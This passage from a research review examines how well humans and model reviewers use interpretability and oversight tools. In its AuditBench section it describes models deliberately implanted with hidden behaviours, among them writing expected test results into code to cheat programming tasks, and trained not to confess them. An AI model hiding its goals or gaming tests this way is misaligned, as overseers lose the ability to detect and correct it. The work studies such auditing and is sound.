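That is a reasonable explanation of these null results, but a weak general rule. Guo and colleagues themselves argue that an explanation can help without containing new information, by drawing attention to what is in the text. Random heatmaps contained no such information and still raised accuracy by seven points, for reasons unrelated to better judgement. A check for complementary information can therefore miss both real help and persuasion. Two experiments analysed after the fact are also little evidence that the check is reliable.

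Better support comes from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used the idea in advance by modifying SHAP attributions to show how each part of a case contributes to the information that human decisions lack. In a randomised online experiment, people who saw both the modified and the ordinary attributions reduced their errors more, relative to unaided decisions, than people who saw only the ordinary ones. This suggests that measuring what people miss can at least help to design a better explanation.

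The LSAT results illustrate another use of an ideal reasoner. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed because people relied on the AI too much. The 2024 re-analysis separates points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely when it disagrees with one's own answer (reliance loss) from points lost by following it on the wrong cases (discrimination loss). For example, a person might disagree with the AI on ten yes-or-no questions, six of which the AI has right. If they follow it on six questions chosen at random, they rely on it to the right extent but can expect only 5.2 correct answers out of ten.

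Guo and colleagues measure the first loss by comparing the scores of two ideal reasoners, one who must follow the AI as often as the participants did and one who is free to choose how often to follow it. On the LSAT questions the two scores were close. Participants did follow the AI too much, but this lowered their scores much less than following it on the wrong questions. Advice to trust the AI less would probably not have helped them much, because they needed some way to recognise its mistakes.

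### A simulated audit with sparse autoencoder features

The most relevant demonstration for interpretability research is an audit by Guo and colleagues, who trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. In each case, an auditor sees an input text and one model's continuation, and must decide whether that model was trained on toxic comments. With the tool, the auditor also sees written descriptions of the one to five most important sparse autoencoder features.

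The experiment used a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of human auditors. The model simulated their decisions both with and without the features, so the "behavioural" value describes how one language model responds to the tool.

The potential value of the features rose with up to three features, then levelled off about 4% below the theoretical value. The simulated auditor realized much less of this value, improving its accuracy by 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five (0.03 to 0.05). Guo and colleagues conclude that the features contain enough information but the auditor fails to extract it, so training auditors may help more than adding features.

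The size of the improvement is open to doubt because the instructions changed along with the tool. Only the instructions used with features described the language model as a security analyst looking for harmful models. This framing can't easily explain the whole pattern, because accuracy did not improve when the model received the same framing with one feature. Qwen3-14B also wrote the feature descriptions, which may have made them easier for it to use than for a person.

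The task was also narrower than a real audit. The simulated auditor judged one text at a time and chose between two known possibilities, while a real auditor can test a model many times but may not know what kind of defect to look for. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of how to calculate the gap between potential and actual use, not as an estimate of how much these features would help people.

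### How far to trust the attainable score

All of these calculations need cases with known answers. Researchers can create such cases for a study of an oversight tool, but often not for a study of ordinary work. One reader of Hullman's blog post, who had studied hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsens, pointed out that if doctors act on a warning and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

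The estimate of R_X can also be far too high. When every case is a different text, a reasoner who has memorised the answers gets them all right but learns nothing that applies to new texts. Guo and colleagues deal with this by sorting similar texts into clusters and letting the ideal reasoner see only the cluster. They choose the clustering that gives the highest score, provided that performance on fresh cases is nearly as good. But a person who reads the full text may notice things the clusters leave out, and could beat the estimated upper limit. The researchers therefore recommend showing participants the clustered material too. Participants in the two older experiments had read complete reviews, so the limits in the re-analysis are estimates, not strict bounds.

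A further difficulty with language model outputs is that R_X can be 100%, which makes comparing with the attainable score the same as comparing with a perfect score. For example, whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct follows from the problem itself, so a reasoner with unlimited time would always judge it correctly. Clustering produces a lower figure, but that figure depends on how well the clusters capture what a careful reader could notice in the time available. For many oversight tasks, the score of skilled reviewers with plenty of time may be a more informative comparison.

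People may also know things that aren't in the recorded material, as when a doctor sees the patient as well as the scan. Guo and colleagues suggest giving the ideal reasoner people's decisions in addition to the material. If the score goes up, people had private information, and the higher score becomes the limit. This works only as far as the decisions reveal what people know. A flag looks the same whether the reviewer was almost certain or slightly suspicious, so R_H may be too low and the human-complementary value too high. Asking people for probabilities reveals more. Hullman and colleagues recommend doing this with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

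The scoring rule can determine whether a task has any potential. In the running example, knowing which answers contradict themselves is worth three points if a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed fault is ten times as bad, the ideal reasoner flags every answer with more than a 9% chance of being faulty. Even answers without a contradiction have a 13% chance, so the reasoner flags everything. It would do the same without reading the answers, so knowing about the contradictions is worth nothing under this rule.

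When it is unclear how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm, Guo and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for every possible threshold between accepting and flagging. If one explanation contains more useful information than another at every threshold, it is more informative however the two errors are weighted. Often neither explanation will be better at every threshold, and then somebody has to decide on the weighting.

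## Replacing human reviewers with models

A person can judge a case for the first time only once, but researchers can give a language model the same case in two fresh sessions, one without the tool and one with it. Partly for this reason, many recent evaluations of interpretability tools use model reviewers instead of human participants. These evaluations can measure very precisely how much a tool helps a model, but the same tool may help people more, less or not at all.

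Model reviewers are also cheap. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated explanations of text classifiers in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran nearly 12,000 audits, 896 for each of 13 sets of tools. With 896 audits, the standard error of a success rate due to chance in individual runs is at most 1.7 percentage points, so even modest tool effects are detectable.

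Researchers can also repeat a model study exactly. Sheshadri and colleagues found a mistake in their training data that made some of the audited models write messages on the user's behalf. They retrained those models and reran all the experiments, which they could not have done with human auditors who had already learned the answers.

Running the same model 896 times amounts to testing one reviewer many times. The runs don't measure how much the tool's effect varies between reviewers, and their small standard error applies only to that model.

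### Audits of implanted behaviours

AuditBench's main results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers implanted each of the 14 behaviours by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It chats with the target model, uses an extra tool if it has one, and stops after writing 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. This standard is generous, because an audit counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong.

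Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the target. Prefilling starts the target's reply with chosen words, user sampling makes the target write the user's messages, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside any chat. Each has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the investigator receives all the results at once.

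| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't use the target's internals. Five others do, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, these five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points. They lowered it by 3.8 points on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target.

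Some successes don't show up in the averages. On one model, the investigator found a hidden behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance. But it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded prefilling.

The researchers also tested the tools' outputs without the investigator. For example, they asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on such tests but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator underused its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues also report in their summary that the investigator often used a productive tool only five to ten times before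 going back to ordinary conversation.

Other tools distracted the investigator. When it had Petri's reports to read, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

Sometimes the investigator missed the significance of good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. One of its sparse autoencoder features was about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Guo and colleagues' simulated auditor also failed to extract much of the information in such features.

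### Predictions about natural behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had implanted. Its method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts mostly from real user conversations. A target model answers each prompt 30 times, and an investigating model looks for something unexpected in the answers. The investigator then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code, and 26 of its 30 answers misstated the range of random numbers the code produces. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the mistake.

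The researchers turn each such edit into a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard edits that fall in between, which is sensible because the standard error of a change measured from two sets of 30 answers can reach 13 points. They also remove claims with vague mechanisms, claims that don't reproduce and edits that change several things at once. This leaves 1,294 claims about Gemma.

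A model reviewer reads the conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline reviewer gets no other information. A reviewer with a tool can also query the target's internal activity up to five times. The three tools are an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about this activity, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes it in free text, and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features.

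The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the reviewer has | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
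| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the reviewers. The researchers also varied how many queries Opus could make and how much each query returned. The differences from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model, and it didn't change when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better instructions and settings.

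Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the natural-language autoencoder's outputs. These usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of true claims. They hinted at a connection for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Alone, these hints predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions of a reviewer that had read the conversation raised its score by only 0.001. The outputs therefore contained information about which claims were true, but the reviewer could already get nearly all of it from the conversation.

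Tools can probably find implanted defects more easily than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves unusual content in a model's internal activity, unrelated to the prompt. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor can read which concepts are active just before the model answers and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing stands out. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerge more diffusely.

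The two benchmarks also involve different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. AuditBench's investigator has to come up with a hypothesis about a whole model, while CHIVE's reviewers only assess a hypothesis someone else proposed. A tool could be good at suggesting hypotheses but poor at checking them.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that natural-language autoencoders help much in explaining a specific behaviour. They took four published cases in which an autoencoder had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of what happened. In every case, the cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, but the same comparison would be useful in human studies, where a tool should be credited only with ideas that reviewers would not have had without it.

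### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A model reviewer can also score well without using the explanation. ConSim tests concept explanations, which break down a classifier's internal activity into concepts and describe each one in a few words. The model reviewer, called a simulator, first reads a task description and sometimes the concepts that matter for each class. In most versions, it also sees examples with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output on new texts that come without explanations.

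The ranking of explanation methods was similar for three simulators, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models. When GPT-4o-mini was given the real class names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference to its score. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself. When they replaced the names with labels like "Class_0", explanations clearly improved its score.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer simulators and more kinds of explanation. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. But simulators that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which requires reproducing more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes. They probably did so because the same texts are hard for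 both models to classify.

Explanations usually raised these scores a little, but their content often mattered little. In a task with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The simulator averaged 0.712 with either method's explanations. Explanations made more difference when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

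Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. The researchers created a mock explanation that only names the predicted class. From it, the simulator learns that "Class_0" means "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier reaches its decisions. It outperformed every real explanation method.

Poché and colleagues stress that these results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations, and they tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters. They recommend using tasks the simulator can't easily solve alone, extra cases where the classifier is wrong, several simulators, and a mock explanation for comparison. Studies with people need similar precautions, since people can tell whether a film review is positive without learning how a classifier works.

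### Comparing people and models on the same items

In 2025, Poché and colleagues acknowledged having no proof that people would rank the explanations in the same order. Giving people and models the same items would test this. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) did so for predictions of a model's answers, dividing the agreement between models and people by the agreement among people. It concluded that GPT-4 could approximate human participants. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) made a similar comparison for tasks with longer outputs.

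Agreement with human reviewers is a weak test of whether a model can replace them in measuring a tool's effect. Suppose people judge 75% of answers correctly, a model judges 90% correctly, and all their mistakes are independent. Two people will agree on 62.5% of the answers, while the model and a person will agree on 70%. By this measure, the model represents people better than another person does. But if a tool raises people's accuracy to 80% and leaves the model's at 90%, a study that uses the model in place of people will miss the effect.

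Comparing the effects themselves is better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses ways to validate simulated participants and includes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of experimental treatments. The predictions correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the average effects in people. This is encouraging, but a correlation doesn't measure whether the effects are the same size. It would be perfect even if every tool helped models twice as much as people.

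The most direct evidence on explanations comes from Hong and Roth, who asked both people and models to predict another model's answers. People worked on a subset of 50 questions with seven altered versions each. Explanations improved predictions for both groups, but the average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker reviewer model and 15 for a stronger one, so the choice of reviewer model can double the estimated benefit.

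The two groups also had slightly different tasks. People always had to guess, whereas the models first decided whether they could infer the answer. On one type of yes-or-no question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected by chance. It had probably declined to answer many of these questions, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often.

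*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first set of experiments from a human study, using seven language models in place of the participants. The original participants had rated explanations of an app's verdicts, such as whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and then predicted its verdicts on new cases. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how well depended on the model and on whether it could remember its earlier answers. People learn over the course of a study, whereas a model that starts each case in a fresh session doesn't, so the researchers had to supply the earlier cases as examples. Fresh sessions make model reviewers convenient, but they also remove this learning, which affects how people use a tool.

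Outside explanation research, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with participants simulated by GPT-4o in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth in the model's writing and judgement, which kept it from simulating people accurately. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) questions the whole practice of simulating participants, but grants that models' answers often match people's. Overall, the comparisons support using models to get a rough idea of which explanations help, but not to estimate how much those explanations help people.

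### What carries over to people

Model reviewers can read far more than people. In CHIVE, five queries to the sparse autoencoder can return 2,400 feature labels for a single claim, and AuditBench's scaffolded tools can return 100 replies at a time. A person would skim most of this or need a much shorter display, which might omit the useful part. But people may do better than models in some respects. A human auditor might well follow up on a feature about programming formats, and three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an earlier audit.

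Models also differ in what misleads them. The natural-language autoencoder had almost no effect on GPT-5.5 and Opus but lowered Gemini's AUROC by 0.14. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations improved weak model reviewers' predictions but worsened those of strong reviewers, which already predicted well and were misled by confident but wrong details. It is hard to know which of these reviewers, if any, resembles a human overseer.

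If a model reviewer does better with a tool's output, and the researchers have ruled out leaked answers and changes in the instructions, then the output contains information that at least one reader can use. The model's score also gives a lower limit for the attainable score, which is otherwise hard to estimate for long texts. But the model may rely on background knowledge that a person lacks, and the result can't show that people would notice the same information or interpret it correctly.

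A null result is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have ignored the tool or not needed it. CHIVE's null result is stronger than most because it held for three reviewers and many settings, and because the researchers checked what one tool's outputs contained. It is good evidence that these tools would not help people make the same predictions, though a person who predicts less accurately without them might still benefit.

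When a company uses a model to audit other models, AuditBench measures the relevant tool effect directly, at least for that auditor and those targets. For human oversight, model reviewers are most useful early in development. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) explores this use for explanations of recommendations, comparing 14 models' ratings of prototypes with a user study. Researchers developing an oversight tool could similarly use models to find confusing displays and overly easy cases before recruiting people to measure the tool effect.

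## Better judgement or a changed readiness to flag

Most studies with human reviewers report accuracy. A tool can raise accuracy by helping reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones, or just by making them flag more or fewer outputs. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who watch an AI system for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

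### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs they flag, and their false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs they flag. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) states that these two rates fully describe performance on a yes-or-no task.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more on average, but some sound answers look odd and some faulty ones look fine, so the two distributions overlap. The reviewer flags an output when suspicion exceeds a threshold, the response criterion. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are

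d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty and sound outputs arouse. It is zero for a reviewer who can't tell them apart. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the reviewer flags readily.

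Suppose a tool raises the hit rate, H, from 50% to 70% and the false-alarm rate, F, from 10% to 30%. If a share q of outputs is faulty, accuracy is qH + (1 − q)(1 − F).

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Accuracy if 30% of outputs are faulty | 78% | 70% |
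| Accuracy if 50% are faulty | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 80% are faulty | 58% | 70% |

Three research teams could test this tool on the same reviewers and conclude that it harms, does nothing or helps, depending only on how many faulty outputs they put in the test. In all three cases, the tool reduces sensitivity, the reviewers' ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. Reviewers catch more faults with the tool because they flag more outputs overall, including sound ones.

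The reviewers could have done better without the tool. A reviewer with the original sensitivity of 1.28 who flagged freely enough to catch 70% of the faults would raise false alarms on only 22% of the sound outputs, compared with 30% with the tool. Even where 80% of outputs are faulty, this reviewer would be accurate about 71.5% of the time, slightly more than with the tool. Telling reviewers to flag more freely might therefore achieve as much as the tool, at much lower cost.

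Faults are usually rarer at work than in an experiment. If 2% of outputs are faulty, the tool in this example lowers accuracy from 89% to 70%. About one flag in 11 is correct without the tool, and about one in 22 with it. An employer who fears missed faults far more than wasted checks may still want reviewers to flag more, which is a question about the scoring rule. But the employer needs to know that the tool makes reviewers flag more without making them better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar case from industry, where quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead.

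### Where d′ can mislead

Researchers with few judgements per person often pool everyone's hits and false alarms before calculating sensitivity (d′), which can produce a false decline. Suppose a tool has no effect on half of the reviewers, who continue to flag 50% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, but makes the other half so suspicious that they flag 90% and 50%. Both groups have a d′ of 1.28, but their pooled rates of 70% and 30% give a d′ of 1.05. A decline in pooled d′ could therefore come from reviewers differing more in their criteria, even if none of them has become worse at spotting faults.

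Calculating d′ for each reviewer avoids this problem but creates another when there are few faulty cases. With six faulty answers, a reviewer whose true hit rate is 70% has a 12% chance of catching all six, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and half to the misses, and does the same for sound answers, but with so few cases it noticeably changes the result. It is usually better to fit one statistical model to all reviewers together, with a separate criterion for each.

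Sensitivity is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful and point out that yes-or-no answers cannot test it, whereas reviewers' ratings of how likely each output is to be faulty can. A four-point scale gives three thresholds, each with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a curve, and the area under it is AUROC, the measure used for the model reviewers in CHIVE. If the assumptions hold, the two sensitivities in the example correspond to areas of 0.82 and 0.77.

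### Agreement and recovery

When the AI gives an answer and people give their own, researchers often report two related rates. Agreement is the share of the AI's correct answers that people also give. Recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which people still find the right one. With only two possible answers, recovery is the hit rate and agreement is one minus the false-alarm rate. With more options, a person can rightly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one, so recovery understates how often people notice a fault. In either case,

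accuracy = a × agreement + (1 − a) × recovery,

where a is the share of cases the AI gets right.

Cohen and colleagues used these rates in three studies. The first was the three-stage reveal with visual puzzles described earlier, in which written explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. In the second, five groups of 20 people solved the same type of puzzle, with eight possible answers. One group worked alone and one saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw either a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles in every group that had it.

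People with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors (13 of 80), and people with probabilities recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), which is weak evidence either way with groups of 20. But people with explanations gave the AI's correct answers about 8 percentage points more often. This pattern looks much like a change in readiness to accept what the AI proposes.

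The ranking of the two formats therefore depends on how good the AI is. In the experiment, where the AI was right 60% of the time, the probabilities led by 3.5 points of accuracy. If agreement and recovery stayed the same, the two formats would be level with an AI that is right about 72% of the time:

21.3 / (21.3 + 8.3) = 0.72.

If the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would lead by about five points. This is a calculation about the study's scoring, not a forecast, since people might behave differently with a better AI. But it shows that the result "probabilities beat explanations" depended on a 60% figure the researchers chose.

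The comparison also has a flaw that no choice of measure can fix, because the groups did not see the same AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, supplied the answers for the explanation group. DCNet, a network that scores the pictures directly, supplied them for the heatmap and probability groups, and the group that saw only answers got half from each. Cohen and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy equal across groups by choosing ten puzzles separately for each one. One system's mistakes may be easier to spot than the other's, and one set of puzzles may be easier for people. Either could produce a difference in recovery even if the probabilities had no effect.

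The first version of the paper, from April 2026, drew a stronger conclusion than these data support. It described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which explanations increase confidence and reliance without improving performance, and sometimes make performance worse. It stated that explanations did worse than probabilities on the puzzles, and it presented selective automation as the most accurate approach. Selective automation takes the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities are more than ten points apart and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The revision reports that no format significantly outperformed the AI's answer alone and that probabilities had only a descriptive lead. It treats selective automation as a benchmark, since no separate group worked under the rule and the researchers calculated its score from the 20 people who had seen the probabilities. The revision's main conclusion,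 that the best form of support depends on the task, is more cautious but still relies partly on comparing groups that had different AIs.

The evidence for the task's importance comes mainly from the third study, in which 80 people answered LSAT questions. Participants saw ChatGPT-5's answers with nothing added, with probabilities, with the model's own explanations, or with explanations by human experts. The group that saw the model's explanations had the highest accuracy and recovery, by a large margin over every other group, and was the only one to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. The probabilities helped little because the model usually assigned its answer a very high probability whether or not it was right.

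The explanations may have succeeded because the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options. A reader who sees the case for the alternatives can weigh it against the AI's choice, which an argument for a single answer doesn't allow.

The reported tests for recovery and for accuracy have exactly the same result, H(3) = 22.30, with the same effect size of 0.254. (H here is the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, not a hit rate.) The effect sizes match because each is calculated from H and the number of participants. The test uses only the rank order of people's scores, so the two results would match if everyone had agreed with the same number of the AI's correct answers, because accuracy would then rank people exactly as recovery does. Agreement was high in this study, but such uniformity among 80 people seems unlikely, and a copying error is at least as plausible. Comparisons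 between pairs of groups separately support the advantage in accuracy, but the claim about recovery needs to be checked against the raw data.

### Six ways of showing the reasoning

In September 2026, Lim and colleagues reported a study that measured hits and false alarms directly. Fifty people looked for errors in model reasoning shown in six formats. The d′ and c values in the table follow from the raw counts in the paper's appendix. The last column covers only people who pointed to a particular step in a faulty trace.

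| Format | Votes for most helpful | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 2.9 | −0.3 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 21 of 22 |
| Several sampled chains | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 2.7 | −0.2 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 12 of 21 |
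| Subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 19 of 21 |
| Reusable template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 2.7 | −0.4 | 12 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that subproblems produced 2.7 times the false-alarm rate of plain steps, 20.8% against 7.7%, but this is a difference of only three judgements. The gap in d′ between the two formats is about 0.6, with a standard error of roughly 0.7, so the data can't show that either format makes people better at detecting errors. The evidence for the preference for structured formats mentioned earlier is equally weak, since the plan format received only two more votes than plain steps.

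The formats differed most clearly in how often readers found the faulty step. Readers of plain steps nearly always identified it, while readers of plans did so only slightly more than half the time. Readers of subproblems also did well, so structure itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. People's impressions again roughly matched the results. They most often named subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, and plain steps as the one that made them easiest to detect.

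The design limits what we can conclude from the hit rates, because each person searched for errors in a single problem shown in all six formats, with errors in only some versions. Anyone who noticed that two versions disagreed had a strong clue that one was wrong. A reviewer at work sees only one version and so would not have this clue. The clue may explain why people caught 25 of 26 errors in the format that gives a direct answer without worked steps.

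The problems were probably also easy. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 that the model had solved correctly in all six formats. They sensibly wanted the answers to be equally correct across formats, but the filter removed the problems on which the model makes its own mistakes. The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, and a model's natural errors may be harder to spot.

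The errors were also unevenly distributed. Lim and colleagues planted errors in every format for arithmetic and logic problems, but only in the subproblem and template formats for factual questions, where they could alter a fact cleanly. All the faulty traces in the other four formats therefore came from arithmetic and logic. If about a third of participants got factual questions, as the balanced assignment suggests, these questions supplied around two thirds of the sound traces in most of those formats. The hit rates and false-alarm rates for those formats then describe different kinds of problem, which makes their d′ hard to compare with that of a format with errors in every kind of problem. Lim and colleagues report the imbalance and warn against comparing benchmarks, but the overall comparison of formats has the same weakness.

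### Doctors and a failing AI

These studies kept the AI's reliability fixed, but *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial in which it fell during the experiment. The participants were 48 people, described in the paper as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They were all told at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It then got 90% of the first ten recordings right, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

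Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half first classified the recording alone, then saw the verdict and could change their answers. The researchers expected the second arrangement, a form of sequential reveal, to protect people from the AI's errors.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. That decline alone doesn't show that the doctors became less vigilant. If they had accepted 84% of the AI's correct verdicts and overruled 58% of its wrong ones throughout, their accuracy would have been the same in both blocks as the figures reported. The doctors' own first judgements are a more telling comparison. Their unassisted accuracy stayed about level throughout, and in the last three blocks it was higher than their accuracy with the AI, so by then they would have done better on average to ignore the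 failing system.

In the last block, doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's verdict ended with 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The result also contrasts with that for the veterinary radiologists described earlier, who rarely changed a diagnosis once they had recorded it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the promise of 96% accuracy may have led the doctors to doubt themselves.

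Every verdict in the last block was wrong, so the block shows how often people overruled bad advice but not how often they would have overruled good advice. Measuring their sensitivity to the AI's errors requires both. The first block had only one wrong verdict, so it provides little evidence of how often people overruled bad advice. The researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block as an extra warning sign, and always presented the blocks in the same order. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of falling reliability, the mismatch and the order.

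Oversight also includes noticing that the system as a whole has failed. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer each time. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

### Ratings of trust and confidence

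Questionnaires take less work than counting hits and false alarms, but the physician trial shows why they can't replace those counts. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors' average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. They were still neutral, on average, after it had been wrong ten times in a row. Among doctors who diagnosed first, confidence in the unaided diagnosis also declined, although the diagnoses were no less accurate. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have seen a mild loss of trust in the AI and wrongly concluded that the doctors had lost skill.

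Ratings can also rise without any improvement in decisions, as happened with explanations in Cohen and colleagues' first study. A *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 people, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, examined an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right, but the effect was much weaker in people with clinical training. A rise in trust alone doesn't show whether people accept more correct answers, more wrong ones or both.

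A tool can also improve people's decisions without making them feel they understand the system better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Showing how the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants who saw the past cases did not report understanding the system any better, so a study that relied on reported understanding would have wrongly rejected this method.

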